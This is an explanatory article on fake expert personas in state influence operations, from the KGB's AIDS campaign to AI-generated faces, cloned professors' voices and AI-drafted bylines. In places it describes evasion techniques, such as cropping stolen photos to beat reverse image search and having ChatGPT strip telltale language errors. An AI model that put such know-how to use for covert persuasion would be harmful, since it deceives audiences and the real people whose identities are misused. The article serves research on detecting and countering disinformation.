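# AI-manufactured expert personas in state influence operations

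## How states used experts before generative AI

An expert persona is a supposed scholar, analyst, journalist or former official whose identity or credentials are false. States, and firms working for them, use such personas in influence operations, which are organised attempts to sway opinion or politics. In *The Breakout Scale*, the investigator Ben Nimmo (2020) reserves the term "influence operation" for efforts that are at least partly covert, meaning that they hide who is behind them. Generative AI models, which produce text, images, voices and video on request, can now create a persona's face, life story and published work. States used expert personas for decades without these models, so the older cases are the baseline for judging what the models have changed.

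### Why a state wants someone else to say it

If a government wants people abroad to believe that a rival's army created a new disease, it can say so itself, but few will believe it because its motive is obvious. It can publish its evidence, but most readers can't check virology. As with nearly every technical claim, they judge whether the person making it is likely to know and whether that person has a reason to lie. A foreign scientist with no visible tie to the government seems knowledgeable and has no obvious reason to lie. Operators believe that credentials make a message more persuasive, but it takes experiments to measure how much they really do.

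States also used experts for more mundane reasons. An opinion editor who would reject a pitch from an intelligence service will read one from a political risk consultant. An accredited organisation can get the floor at the UN Human Rights Council without sounding like a hostile embassy. If somebody exposes an expert, the government can disown him by saying that it only quoted him.

The Soviet AIDS campaign of the 1980s used an anonymous expert. On 17 July 1983 the Indian newspaper Patriot, a known front for KGB disinformation, printed a front-page letter from an unnamed "well-known American scientist and anthropologist" who blamed AIDS on Pentagon experiments at Fort Detrick, the US Army's biological research site in Maryland. On 7 September 1985 the KGB sent Bulgarian state security a telegram asking for help in spreading the story, and pointed to "facts" that had already appeared in the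 Indian press. The historian Christopher Nehring found the telegram in an archive in Sofia, and the Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”* explains its background. According to East Carolina University's *Operation Denver* (2023), the Soviet paper Literaturnaya Gazeta published the charge on 30 October 1985 and cited the Patriot letter in support.

This is information laundering, which means passing a message through a chain of outlets until its original source is no longer visible. The unnamed American scientist at the start of the chain was probably invented.

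### Four kinds of expert

Operators have four kinds of expert to choose from, and what separates them is how much the audience gets wrong.

A sincere credentialed outsider is a real person with real credentials whom state media quote because their existing view suits the state. The audience is misled, if at all, only about how many other experts agree. A paid or undisclosed expert is also real and may believe every word, but the state's money, help or direction stays hidden. An impersonated expert is a real person whose name, face, voice or work is used without consent, so the endorsement is false. An invented expert does not exist. "Expert persona" covers impersonated and invented experts, plus the occasional real person who claims credentials they don't have.

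Giving airtime to a sincere outsider is not in itself a covert operation. Every broadcaster picks its guests, and viewers who know which state owns the channel can allow for that. The selection may still mislead badly, as any editorial selection can. Platforms make a similar distinction. Meta, which owns Facebook, removes what it calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which its *Q4 2024 Adversarial threat report* defines as coordinated manipulation of public debate in which fake accounts are central. A real professor with strange opinions on a state channel falls well outside that definition.

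Democracies, too, have long used experts whose ties to the state were undisclosed. *Go Ask Alice* (2017), published on the left-leaning American site CounterPunch, recounts that CIA director William Colby admitted in 1973 to having "some three dozen" reporters on the agency's payroll. They were real, working journalists whose readers didn't know the CIA was also paying them.

### Jakob Segal and the AIDS campaign

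Jakob Segal, a Soviet and East German biologist, gave the KGB a more credible source than an anonymous letter. He and his wife Lilli wrote a study, "AIDS: Its Nature and Origin", which attributed the virus to American weapons research. In August and September 1986 it circulated at the summit of the Non-Aligned Movement in Harare, in a brochure titled "AIDS: USA home-made evil, NOT out of AFRICA". The venue was important because many Africans felt that the West was blaming them for the pandemic. According to East Carolina University, the KGB made a rival account of the disease's origin a major focus of its work. In 1987 the KGB told the Bulgarians that Segal's writings had won great renown and found considerable resonance in African countries, though it may have exaggerated because it was praising its own campaign to an ally.

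It is unclear whether Segal was a sincere outsider or a hidden asset. By the summer of 1986 the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, had registered him, his wife or both as "contact persons" under the codename "Diagnosis". Contact persons didn't have to know that they were dealing with the Stasi, though according to the Wilson Center account Segal likely knew or could have guessed. One Stasi office gave him at least one piece of advice on the study before the Harare summit, but it is unclear whether he took it. Wolfgang Mutz, deputy head of the Stasi's department for covert influence, hinted to Bulgarian colleagues that his service had helped to photocopy and distribute the brochure. He also claimed that it had drawn Segal to the subject. Segal always maintained that he began on his own initiative in the summer of 1985. The files that might settle the matter are mostly gone,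 since about 90 per cent of the records of the Stasi's foreign intelligence arm did not survive 1989 and 1990.

Scholars still disagree about how much the Stasi mattered. *Were our critics right about the Stasi* gives the leading roles to the KGB and to Segal, as an "independent conspiracy theorist", and finds that the Stasi's part was far smaller than two of its former officers claimed after German reunification. Those officers had some reason to exaggerate it, and so did Mutz. The most likely reading of the surviving evidence is that Segal believed his thesis and that two intelligence services helped promote it without disclosing their role. That places him between the sincere outsider and the outsider with undisclosed state backing. A delegate in Harare would have been right to think that a real biologist held this view, but would have misunderstood how the brochure reached the meeting.

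Besides Segal, the KGB and the Stasi relied on forged documents and inaccurate testimony from purported experts, according to History News Network's *Lessons From Operation 'Denver,' the KGB’s Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign*. The campaign effectively ended when Izvestiya, a major Soviet newspaper, printed an article by two Soviet scientists denying that AIDS was man-made. The American reaction had made the campaign too damaging to continue, and Soviet doctors needed accurate information because the disease was spreading inside the USSR. Russia's intelligence service acknowledged the KGB's role in 1992.

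Even so, the French edition of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, was citing Segal's thesis in February 2018. Segal is real, so he can't be discredited the way an invented expert can, by proof that he doesn't exist. This may be the biggest advantage a real person has over a persona.

State media can even use an expert who disagrees with them. In 2014, Russian outlets promoted a theory that Western governments had engineered Ebola. The historian Douglas Selvage pointed out its resemblance to the AIDS story in an interview with Voice of America. The Russian channel RT reposted the video on its website, where commenters, some of them possibly paid, filled the page with the Ebola theory.

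### A dead professor at the United Nations

One network used nearly every kind of expert at once. Machado, Alaphilippe and colleagues (2020), of the Brussels non-profit EU DisinfoLab, called it Indian Chronicles and dated its start to 2005. Its operators ran more than 750 fake media outlets across 119 countries and revived at least ten defunct organisations that still held UN accreditation. One of these had existed to promote canned food, but after its revival it mostly sent Geneva-based students to the UN to talk about Pakistan.

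Louis B. Sohn, a prominent scholar of international law, had chaired the Commission to Study the Organization of Peace, an American body that became inactive in the late 1970s and was revived in 2005. Sohn died in 2006, but the network's records list him as attending a Human Rights Council meeting in 2007 and taking part in an event in Washington in 2011. He is a clear example of an impersonated expert, because his reputation was genuine and he could not object to its use.

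The same network also used living people who contributed willingly. EU Chronicle, a fake magazine on European affairs with fake journalists, attracted opinion pieces signed or endorsed by 11 members of the European Parliament in under six months. Some of the politicians presumably meant what they wrote, but their readers didn't know who had built the magazine. ANI, one of India's largest news agencies, then reported the pieces to Indian audiences as coming from independent media.

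Machado and colleagues worked largely from the registration histories of more than 550 internet domains, many from years when operators took less care to hide their names. The records led them to the Srivastava Group, an Indian family's organisation. The researchers describe the operation as serving Indian interests, but they do not show that the Indian government ordered it. Attribution means establishing who operates a persona and on whose behalf, and here only the operator is well established. Paulo Casaca, a former member of the European Parliament mentioned in the report, said parts of it lacked support. The researchers amended a few details and stood by the rest.

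The practice continued largely unchanged after it was exposed. In a 2023 follow-up, Machado and Alaphilippe found ANI quoting bloggers and geopolitical experts who did not exist. Their online profiles described them as James Bond fans, basketball players and management consultants. ANI also quoted IFFRAS, a Canadian think tank that had dissolved in 2014, around 200 times between May 2021 and January 2023, according to The News Minute's *News agency ANI quotes think tank, geopolitical experts that don’t exist*. According to Dawn's *Ghost experts, non-existent think tanks fuel India’s disinfo drive*, the IFFRAS website listed real Canadian professors as speakers at a conference they never attended and carried invented quotations from them. Dawn is a Pakistani newspaper with an interest in the story, but on this point it was repeating EU DisinfoLab's findings.

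### Invented commentators, 2016 to 2022

The best-documented invented expert is "Alice Donovan", because the editors she fooled wrote about their search for her. Her first email reached CounterPunch in late February 2016 at 3:26 a.m., which was the middle of the day in Moscow (*Kremlin trolls burned across the Internet as Washington debated options*, a Washington Post investigation in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2017). She introduced herself as a beginner freelance journalist. Over 18 months, CounterPunch ran five of her articles, mostly short pieces critical of American policy in Syria and Venezuela, and never paid her for them. In all, its editors traced 28 stories under her name on more than a dozen sites.

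CounterPunch's editors first heard that something was wrong with Alice Donovan on 30 November 2017, when a Washington Post reporter rang about a leaked FBI document. The FBI had been tracking Donovan from early on and had told none of the editors. CounterPunch emailed her and got no answer, then started phoning the 27 or more Alice Donovans in the New York area but soon gave up. Next they tried to prove that she was not real, but couldn't. She had two email accounts, a Twitter profile, a Pinterest page, translations into French and Portuguese, and a list of publications. The Washington Post itself used this kind of online footprint as one of its tests for freelance contributors. A text search finally exposed her by turning up one of her articles, word for word, under the name "Sophie Mangal", whom Bellingcat's *Details on Newly Uncovered GRU Online Personas* (2017) treats as the same persona.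 A US indictment later named Donovan among the personas run by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, as DFRLab's *#TrollTracker* (2018) reports. The GRU had used such personas before. A Russian military report from February 2014, intercepted by Western intelligence, describes invented personas spreading disinformation on social media in support of the campaign in Ukraine.

Donovan had very little backstopping, the intelligence term for the biographies, photographs, past articles and profiles that help a false identity survive a quick check. She had 49 Twitter followers and one photograph, of a woman looking at a phone. This was enough to get her published, because each site that ran her work made it easier to place articles on the next.

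By 2020 operators were putting in more effort. The Daily Beast's *Right-Wing Media Outlets Duped by a Middle East Propaganda Campaign* exposed at least 19 invented commentators who had placed more than 90 opinion pieces in 46 publications within about a year. The pieces praised the United Arab Emirates and called for a harder line on Qatar, Turkey and Iran. "Raphael Badani", a columnist at the conservative American site Newsmax, claimed degrees from George Washington and Georgetown universities and a post as an analyst at the US Department of Labor. Someone had taken his photographs from a San Diego businessman, then mirrored and cropped them, which defeats an ordinary reverse image search. "Cindy Xi" claimed a doctorate from the National University of Singapore, which could find no record of her. A few of the faces were AI-generated, including that of "Joseph Labba", who had an ear without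 creases and three front teeth instead of four.

Marc Owen Jones, an academic in Qatar, first noticed suspicious posts, which The Daily Beast then investigated. Most of the personas wrote for two websites that shared a Google Analytics account and an IP address. International Policy Digest had withdrawn one of the network's articles in September 2019 over its sourcing, but had published another of the network's personas by November. When the story broke, most outlets deleted the pieces, several without explanation. Human Events kept its article up and adopted the argument as its own. The Daily Beast names no operator, so the case for a state behind the network rests on whose interests the articles served. Those interests suggest a state, but lobbyists and wealthy private backers would want the same articles.

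"Oliver Taylor" came to light the same month, and the evidence of state involvement is even weaker. He was supposedly a student at the University of Birmingham, so more a young commentator than an expert. The Jerusalem Post, the Times of Israel, Arutz Sheva and The Algemeiner, an American Jewish newspaper, all published his work. In The Algemeiner he called the London academic Mazen Masri and Masri's wife "known terrorist sympathizers", which they deny. Masri looked up Taylor's photograph, thought something was off about the face, and alerted reporters. Reuters' *Deepfake used to attack activist couple shows new disinformation frontier* (2020) reports that six specialists examined the portrait and judged it synthetic. The university had no record of a student matching him, and his phone number led to an error message. Reuters could not find out who was behind him. Explaining why nobody had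 checked, The Algemeiner's editor said, "We're not a counterintelligence operation." The Times of Israel's opinion editor worried that defences against impostors would also shut out unknown writers with something to say.

Those two cases show the state of the art in 2020, when AI could supply a fake expert's face but people still wrote every word of the biography and articles. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which two models compete until one produces convincing fakes, could make a portrait that no image search would match to a real person.

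"Wilson Edwards", a supposed Swiss biologist, needed almost no supporting background because the outlets that made him famous did not want to check who he was. According to Meta's *November 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021), someone opened a Facebook account in that name at 05:49 UTC on 24 July 2021, two days after China reportedly rejected a World Health Organization plan for further study of the origins of COVID-19. For a few hours "Edwards" posted about dieting and the Olympics. At 15:53 he wrote that WHO sources and fellow researchers had complained of American pressure and intimidation. He posted the same text three more times within the hour and never posted again.

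The campaign to amplify the post drew hardly any response from real users. Some 200 fake accounts liked it, and about 100 more pasted a link to it, always next to the same Yahoo News article. Employees of Chinese state infrastructure companies in over 20 countries pasted the same pair of links. One in Indonesia accidentally included the instructions in Chinese, which asked colleagues to report results by 15:00 the next day. It was the Chinese state press that made "Edwards" famous. Global Voices' *China state media erases references to fictitious Swiss biologist* (2021) records that within a week People's Daily had an opinion piece attributing his charge against Washington to a "Swiss biologist". On 10 August the Swiss embassy in Beijing said it could find no Swiss citizen and no academic articles under that name, and asked Chinese media to take the stories down, according to Swissinfo. Chinese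 outlets then removed their references to him. Meta tied the fake accounts to people in mainland China, including staff of a security firm, Sichuan Silence Information Technology. It also saw Chinese officials interact with the post less than an hour after it first appeared, but treated them as separate from the network.

Western states have also run fake experts. *Unheard Voice* (August 2022), a report by the research firm Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, analyses accounts that Twitter removed for platform manipulation and spam, and Meta for coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Over almost five years the accounts had promoted the interests of the United States and its allies in the Middle East and Central Asia. The report describes sham news outlets with invented staff, GAN-generated faces, a doctored photograph of a Puerto Rican actor, and accounts that targeted Iranians and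 gave their owners' professions as "teacher" or "political analyst". The personas' claims to expertise were thin, and the average tweet drew 0.49 likes. The two most-followed accounts in the Twitter data openly declared a link to the US military.

The researchers did not name an operator. Three months later, Meta linked the network to "individuals associated with the US military" in its *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022), which describes misuse the company found and stopped on its own services. Meta added that the accounts kept American business hours. It attributed the network only to individuals and did not identify who gave the order.

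In *Fewer Bots, More Ads*, Renée DiResta (2026) follows up on earlier work she co-wrote. She finds a newer set of Pentagon-linked news sites that buy their audience with advertising and no longer seem to need fake fans. The advertising brought them more than 67 million views on X. DiResta could not verify 31 of the sites' 55 bylines, but she does not call them fake, and some may be pseudonyms that protect local writers.

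### The Breakout Scale

Nimmo's Breakout Scale is the usual measure of how far messages like these spread. It has six categories, from 1 for the least spread to 6 for the most.

| Category | What puts an operation there | An example from Nimmo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It stays on one platform, inside the community where the operators planted it | A Polish Twitter campaign of 2017 that produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and fizzled out within hours |
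| 2 | It spreads to new communities on one platform, or sits on several platforms without spreading | Spamouflage Dragon, a pro-Chinese spam network on three platforms, whose reactions all came from its own accounts |
| 3 | It spreads to new communities on several platforms, but not to mainstream media | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory, before the press reported it |
| 4 | Mainstream media outside social media carry it | Reuters briefly reported a false story about Qatar's World Cup from a fake Iranian-run website |
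| 5 | A celebrity or politician repeats it | Donald Trump repeated a claim about Google and Hillary Clinton that Sputnik had boosted |
| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | Senior Democratic Party officials resigned after Russian hackers' haul of emails came out in 2016 |

The scale measures an operation's spread, which Nimmo distinguishes from its effect. He doesn't think investigators can measure changes in opinion while an operation is live. As a caution, he cites two rival rallies in Houston that Russian trolls organised from St Petersburg in May 2016. He first thought they were a success, then learned that fewer than a dozen people had come to one and about 60 to the other. An operation's category can also rise and fall over time. Hostile coverage counts towards spread, so a newspaper that exposes a persona can move the operation up the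 scale.

Expert personas don't quite fit the scale. Nimmo had in mind messages that start on social media and later spread to newspapers. "Badani" and his colleagues started in newspapers, so strictly speaking they were at Category 4 from the day an established paper ran the network's first article. The network arguably reached Category 5 when Nathalie Goulet, a French senator, applauded a piece by its "Lin Nguyen". Indian Chronicles could be placed in Category 6, because Machado and colleagues say it helped provoke Pakistan's government into summoning the Swiss ambassador.

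"Edwards" is harder to place on Nimmo's scale, which defines a breakout as organic spread into new communities. If People's Daily and the Global Times count as ordinary mainstream media, Edwards reached Category 4 within a week. If they count as part of the same state effort, he never got past Category 2. The second reading seems better, because the papers were repeating a claim that suited the government that controls them.

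*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes a related criticism, that the scale works better for operations that aim to go viral than for those that don't. Operations that use invented analysts often don't aim to go viral. No Twitter account in the "Badani" network ever had more than a few dozen followers, but one of the network's articles still reached a senator.

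## Giving an expert a face, a voice and a life story

Like most personas of her generation, Alice Donovan consisted of a name, a picture and some articles, and nobody ever heard her speak. Cost was part of the reason, since an operator had to hire an actor to put an invented analyst on camera. A viewer might then recognise the actor, or the actor might reveal the operation.

Generative AI has removed most of the work of inventing an expert's face, voice and life story. Meta identifies generative AI in every covert network described in the August 2026 edition of its *Adversarial Threat Report*. By its account, only the best-resourced operators had used it before, and only occasionally. But in several of the newest cases, operators stole a photograph or a whole account when they could have generated one.

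### The portrait

Before image generators, an operator who needed a face for a persona stole a real person's photo. The original stays online, where a reverse image search may find it, along with the real person's name. The search reduces a picture to a compact numerical summary of its shapes, colours and textures, then looks for similar summaries in an index of published pictures. Mirroring and cropping a picture change its summary, which is presumably why whoever ran "Raphael Badani" did both.

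An image model composes a new face from what it has learned about faces in general, so a reverse image search for a generated portrait finds lookalikes but no earlier copy. That result is weak evidence that the portrait is fake, because a search for most people's holiday photographs would also find no copy. The search becomes useful only once the persona has been in use for a while, when it may find the same face under a second name.

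Early generators made mistakes that a careful reader could spot, such as the three front teeth of "Joseph Labba". They were also trained on tightly cropped photographs and tended to put the eyes at the same point in every picture, so the eyes lined up across a set of fake profiles. Newer models seldom make these mistakes, and they can produce many pictures of the same persona. The March edition of Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) covers an Iranian network aimed at the United States. One of its leading personas was a supposed American political scientist with a doctorate, and others posed as a cartoonist from Albania and a campaigner for women's rights. These accounts had several high-quality AI portraits, whereas Donovan had one photograph.

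Some operators still steal photographs for their personas, even when they use AI for other tasks. Meta attributed one network to Inter-Services Public Relations (ISPR), the media wing of the Pakistani military. Its operators used AI to pick targets, write in English and Urdu, and make video, but they stole photographs of people in regional dress for many of their invented journalists and activists from Balochistan, a restive Pakistani province.

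A second Iranian network, which mainly targeted Nigeria and South Africa, also used pictures of local people as profile photos, overlaid with activist symbols. Its personas were researchers, nurses and women's rights advocates. They posted in local activist groups on Facebook against the West and against African governments that were normalising relations with Israel. According to Meta, the operators reserved AI for polished graphics. This may have been a practical choice, since a supposed Nigerian nurse has to look convincing to Nigerians and a photograph of a real local person already does.

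A stolen photograph also gets past software that looks only for AI images. Resemble AI's *The Deepfake Watchlist* (2026) repeats findings from an investigation by the trade magazine Press Gazette into four invented finance journalists. They were apparently part of a commercial scheme with no known link to a state. Resemble AI sells deepfake detection, so it has an interest in the subject, but two of its examples are not deepfakes. The portrait of "Luis Aureliano" scanned as 0 per cent AI-generated and closely resembles a chef in Tel Aviv. The face of "Joe Liebkind" came from a free Flickr photograph that has also appeared in Wikipedia's article on hipsters.

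### The biography

Language models can almost instantly write fifty distinct biographies in a language their user speaks badly, a task that used to be much harder than inventing one. Michigan Public (2024) reported an early case, in which OpenAI found that an Israeli operation had used AI to create fictitious personas and write their bios. Meta and OpenAI traced the operation to Stoic, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv. Its fake accounts posed as Jewish students, African Americans and concerned citizens, and praised Israel's military to audiences in the United States, Canada and Israel. Meta banned the firm and sent it a cease and desist letter.

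Operators could also do careful work by hand. Since 2022 a network that Meta attributes to Azerbaijanis living in Iran and Germany had been running fake accounts that listed relationship status, education and a specific profession. Some posed as members of the Azerbaijani diaspora in Moscow and wrote in Russian. AI has mainly made this work cheaper and increased the number of languages an operator can manage.

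Many operators used to give themselves away with language mistakes, and they still do when they forget to use a language model. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators who promoted the International Burke Institute, a fake think tank, and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clue that they were Russian. One of them also had ChatGPT draw a profile picture for a Telegram channel that posed as an American outlet, but apparently nobody asked it to check the channel's description, which promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

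That case also points to a new weakness. Operators now type instructions they once kept in their heads, such as "don't sound Russian", into a service whose provider can read them.

### The posting history

A newly created account looks suspicious, as "Wilson Edwards" showed. The old remedy was to create accounts early and wait. Before Hungary's 2026 election, Russian operators renamed a set of dormant pages all at once, just before their campaign began. Some of the pages had been created months earlier and stocked with legitimate news. Operators may also be able to buy aged accounts. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that someone had mass-produced in Pakistan, and it believes the owner was storing them until they had aged. Meta came across them while investigating fraud and has not connected them to any influence operation.

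Operators now use AI to fill out personas and to do some of the work of running them. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. The accounts' operators asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms.

The Iranian network with the political scientist relied on other people's posts. Its "creator" personas mixed political material with general news, reshared posts by well-known pro-Palestinian voices and tagged them, hoping for a repost. Simpler "amplifier" accounts then liked and commented on the personas' posts. Real communities hardly responded, and Meta removed the network early.

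The operators came back quickly, but with accounts that posted almost nothing but comments, and they put little effort into backstories. If AI had made detailed personas effortless to create, the operators would presumably have rebuilt the old ones. A good persona evidently still takes human time, or at least takes longer to build than Meta's enforcement allows.

A fake expert is most convincing with a real person's history. In *Operation Overload*, Fecher, Warren and colleagues (2026) followed a pro-Russian network on Bluesky, a social media service similar to X, in January and February 2025. The network copied the identities of moderately well-known people, from political candidates to university staff, who were on X but had not yet joined Bluesky. It then used them to push right-wing German politics around the federal election. The same operation has also broken into Bluesky accounts belonging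 to professors, journalists and artists, according to a New York Times report that NewsX summarised. Anyone who checks one of these hijacked accounts finds the owner's real history up to the first fake video.

### The voice

Invented commentators who wrote opinion pieces didn't need a voice, and few had one. Giving them one meant paying a native speaker, who then knew about the operation. Speech models removed that requirement. They can read a script in a stock voice that belongs to nobody, or use a recording of a particular person to read new text in something close to that person's voice.

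Academics are unusually exposed to the second method because so many of their lectures and interviews are online. Recorded Future (2024), a threat intelligence company, still described Operation Overload's AI voice-overs as exploratory, but a few months later they were routine. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London research organisation, collected 135 items that the operation posted on X between January and March 2025. ISD reported in *Stolen voices* (2025) that about 40 per cent of the videos combined apparently real footage of academics, reporters or police officers with AI-generated speech.

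### Video, from newsreaders to analysts

Synthetic people on video started out as newsreaders. In February 2023 Graphika reported that Spamouflage, the pro-Chinese spam network, had been sharing clips from a fictitious outlet called "Wolf News". Its two presenters were stock characters from Synthesia, a commercial service that companies mostly use for things like training videos. One clip attacked American inaction on gun violence and another stressed the need for China and the United States to cooperate. The delivery was wooden and almost nobody watched. Any Synthesia customer could use the same faces, so the presenters could not build reputations of their own.

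Other operations imitated a real newsreader instead of inventing a persona. AAP's *Deepfake TV report fabricates assassination plot* describes a clip in which a real presenter from the French channel France 24 appears to announce that Emmanuel Macron cancelled a visit to Ukraine because of a plot to kill him. France 24 called the footage a deepfake and said Russian propaganda sites had shared it first.

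A fake newsreader only has to face the camera and read once, but a fake analyst has to come back the next week with the same face, and it has to match his profile picture. Until recently, keeping a face consistent was hard. A GAN, the kind of model behind most fake portraits of 2020, turns a list of random numbers into a face, and a new list gives a new person. Adjusting the numbers to turn the head tended to change the nose or the age as well. Models that work from written descriptions had a similar problem, because "grey-haired economist with glasses" fits many people and the model would produce a different one each time. Video was harder still, because a minute of footage has about 1,500 frames and a face that changes slightly from one to the next seems to melt. Newer systems can take pictures of one face as a reference and keep to it in later stills and clips.

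The ISPR network put photorealistic AI "journalists" into video interviews on its pages. In its August edition, Meta introduced the term "full-stack synthetic personas" for accounts where AI generates several parts of the identity. Its main example is the network around the Burke Institute, whose invented analysts, investigative journalists and former government employees had AI-generated profile photographs and videos in which they talked to the camera. AI also produced supporting material for these personas, such as bios, research articles and graphics.

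The clearest case of AI videos matching a persona's photographs comes from a network that Meta attributes to ANO Dialog, a state-linked organisation that Moscow's city government founded in 2019. Ahead of Armenia's parliamentary elections in June 2026, the network promoted the "Strong Armenia" party and the Russian-Armenian billionaire Samvel Karapetyan in Armenia and among Armenians in Germany, France and the United States. One likely AI-generated persona was "Ani", supposedly a 25-year-old living between Berlin and Yerevan who gave her honest opinions about Armenia. The network's AI videos stayed visually consistent with its generated profile photographs, which Meta says would once have taken significant manual effort. Ani was not presented as an expert, but the same technique would work equally well for a fake retired general.

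Meta found that networks linked to Russia and Iran, and companies that run influence operations for hire, were using AI video. Some made talking heads, while others made cartoons or advertisements. Meta doesn't say how many of the talking heads came from each group, so the safest conclusion is that both the state-linked networks and the companies now have AI video tools.

The networks with the most relevant personas compare as follows, using the follower counts that Meta published when it removed them.

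| Network and target | Personas | Faces | Followers of Facebook Pages / Instagram accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burke Institute (Russia), Western audiences | Analysts, journalists, former officials | AI portraits with matching AI video | 200 / 200 |
| ANO Dialog (Russia), Armenia and its diaspora | Diaspora commentators | AI portraits with matching AI video | 9,600 / 10,400 |
| Iranian network, United States | Political scientist, activist, cartoonist | Several AI portraits | 15 / 41,000 |
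| Iranian network, Africa | Researchers, nurses, activists | Pictures of local people | 12,800 / 4,200 |
| ISPR (Pakistan), domestic audience | Journalists, activists | Stolen photographs, some AI video | 64,000 / 5,000 |

The most complete personas had the smallest following, even though their operators spent about $6,400 on advertising. Follower counts are a poor measure, though, since the Iranian network aimed at the United States had 41,000 Instagram followers and negligible engagement from real communities. Five networks are also too few to conclude that a better face doesn't help, but nothing in these cases suggests that a convincing face attracts an audience by itself.

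Meta credits its detection of these networks to account behaviour, technical traces and links between accounts, not to flaws in the generated faces, although it says forensic analysis can still tell AI video from real footage in most of the cases it reviewed. For the Burke Institute network, it also had a tip from OpenAI.

### Real professors, cloned

A real professor already has the reputation that an invented analyst would have to build. Some operators use only a real expert's name. The Burke Institute listed at least three current or former experts of an American think tank, none of whom had heard of the institute, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. Operation Overload, which researchers also call Matryoshka or Storm-1679, uses experts' faces and voices as well.

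The Insider's *Fake AI versions of world-renowned academics are spreading claims* described the method in December 2024. Each video opens with genuine footage of a scholar giving their name and usually a famous affiliation, then cuts to other images while a clone of the scholar's voice continues. The Insider, an investigative outlet that covers Russia, worked with Bot Blocker, a volunteer project that tracks the operation. They found videos impersonating academics from Cambridge, Harvard, Princeton, Bristol, Cumbria and Sciences Po in Paris. The videos used the cloned voices to argue that sanctions were hurting Europe, that the West should stop arming Ukraine and that Ukraine should give up territory to Russia.

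One fake video uses the historian Ronald Hutton, of the University of Bristol. In the original recording he talks about folklore and vampires. The fake also starts with folklore, but then a portrait of Volodymyr Zelensky appears and Hutton's cloned voice says the Ukrainian president is a vampire who feeds on the lives of his soldiers. The university analysed the video at The Insider's request and confirmed the use of AI. Hutton said the political statements "are not my own, and do not represent my views".

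Most such fakes are exposed because they open with real footage of a real expert. Someone can find the original recording, or a reporter can ask the expert whether he said the words. Neither check works on an invented analyst. The cutaway from the speaker is also a clue, since it saves the forger from having to match his lips to the new words.

ISD found that the operation cloned academics about four times as often as people from any other sector. Its explanation, which seems right, is that the public treats professors as authorities but generally doesn't know what they look or sound like. Most viewers would notice if a president's voice were slightly off, but few have heard a historian of folklore often enough to tell. The fakes showed academics praising terrorists, criticising vaccines and attacking politicians, and ISD warns that the people impersonated could face threats or trouble at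 work.

Hardly any real people seem to have watched the professor videos. Hundreds of accounts with very few followers, many apparently stolen, reposted each one on X. In ISD's sample, all the engagement came within a single minute shortly after posting, which points to bots. The one exception was a video falsely claiming that the American aid agency USAID had paid celebrities to visit Ukraine. It passed 4.2 million views after a well-known conspiracy account shared it, but it did not feature a professor.

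The Insider's *Russian disinfo network "Matryoshka" is migrating to Bluesky* reported that the operation moved to Bluesky within weeks, where its videos again followed a real introduction with a false continuation. Of the first four videos there, the most popular had 288 reposts and another had four, according to a copy of the report in the AI Incident Database. The cloned professors seem to belong in Category 2 of Nimmo's Breakout Scale, because they appeared on several platforms but did not spread on any of them.

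The posts may be aimed at newsrooms and fact-checkers as well as ordinary viewers. They tag these organisations with lines such as "You can confirm or deny this information, can't you?" *Operation Overload*, by the Finnish company CheckFirst with Reset Tech, counted more than 700 emails to such organisations and nearly 600 separate fakes between September 2024 and mid-2025. The fakes used the identities of over 180 people and institutions. Checking each cloned professor takes someone an afternoon, and the debunking may reach more people than the fake did. CheckFirst therefore asks journalists not to report on single fakes without describing the campaign behind them.

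Platforms have responded unevenly. CheckFirst found that Bluesky had acted against most of the accounts involved, while about 80 per cent of the posts ISD identified were still up on X. Recorded Future (2025) judged in mid-February, shortly before the German election, that Overload and four related operations had very likely not meaningfully changed voters' behaviour. The operators have continued, and before Germany's state elections in 2026 the broadcaster DW identified more than 180 of the operation's fake posts on X, Bluesky and TikTok. Some accused a Left Party candidate of murder, and others invented sex parties and a grading scandal at the Bauhaus University in Weimar.

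People with no connection to a government also clone professors. In December 2025 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact reported on TikTok videos in which a copy of David Taylor-Robinson, a professor of public health at the University of Liverpool, discussed the menopause and recommended supplements. The real Taylor-Robinson works on children's health. The videos were made to sell something, and nobody has shown that a state was involved.

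## Publishing articles under invented bylines

Operation Overload's cloned professors had famous employers but drew almost no viewers. Invented columnists have reached more people with far simpler personas, because an opinion piece accepted by a real publication reaches that publication's readers. "Alice Donovan" got articles published this way in 2016 with one photograph. On 8 October 2026, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, OpenAI reported that a team in Iran had done the same with seven invented journalists, in an operation it named "Bogus Bylines". The team had typed so much of its work into ChatGPT that OpenAI could follow the articles from draft to pitch, a stage outsiders rarely see.

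### From a topic to a reprint

To publish an article under an invented byline, an operation has to choose a subject, write a draft, translate it into the publication's language and get an editor to accept the pitch. The article runs again elsewhere if a syndication service distributes it or another site republishes it. AI helps a great deal with some of these steps and hardly at all with others.

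The Iranian team wanted Americans to turn against the 2026 war between Iran, Israel and the United States, so choosing a subject took little work. Most of its articles were about that war.

It is less clear how much of the drafting ChatGPT did. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising the Washington Post, describes about 100 "AI-generated" articles. Other sources describe a smaller role for it. According to Mina's *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (2026), the operators gave ChatGPT drafts that were already in English and asked it to improve them. It is unclear whether people or another model wrote those drafts.

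A model saves the most labour on translation and polish. The Iranian operators typed their instructions in Persian and got finished text in Persian and English, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026). In *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues studied people who make political AI content in India and people who fight propaganda in Taiwan, and found that AI made working across languages and formats more efficient and helped users evade detection. The Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious, so they are a poor guide to how covert operators behave, but covert operators get the same help with English.

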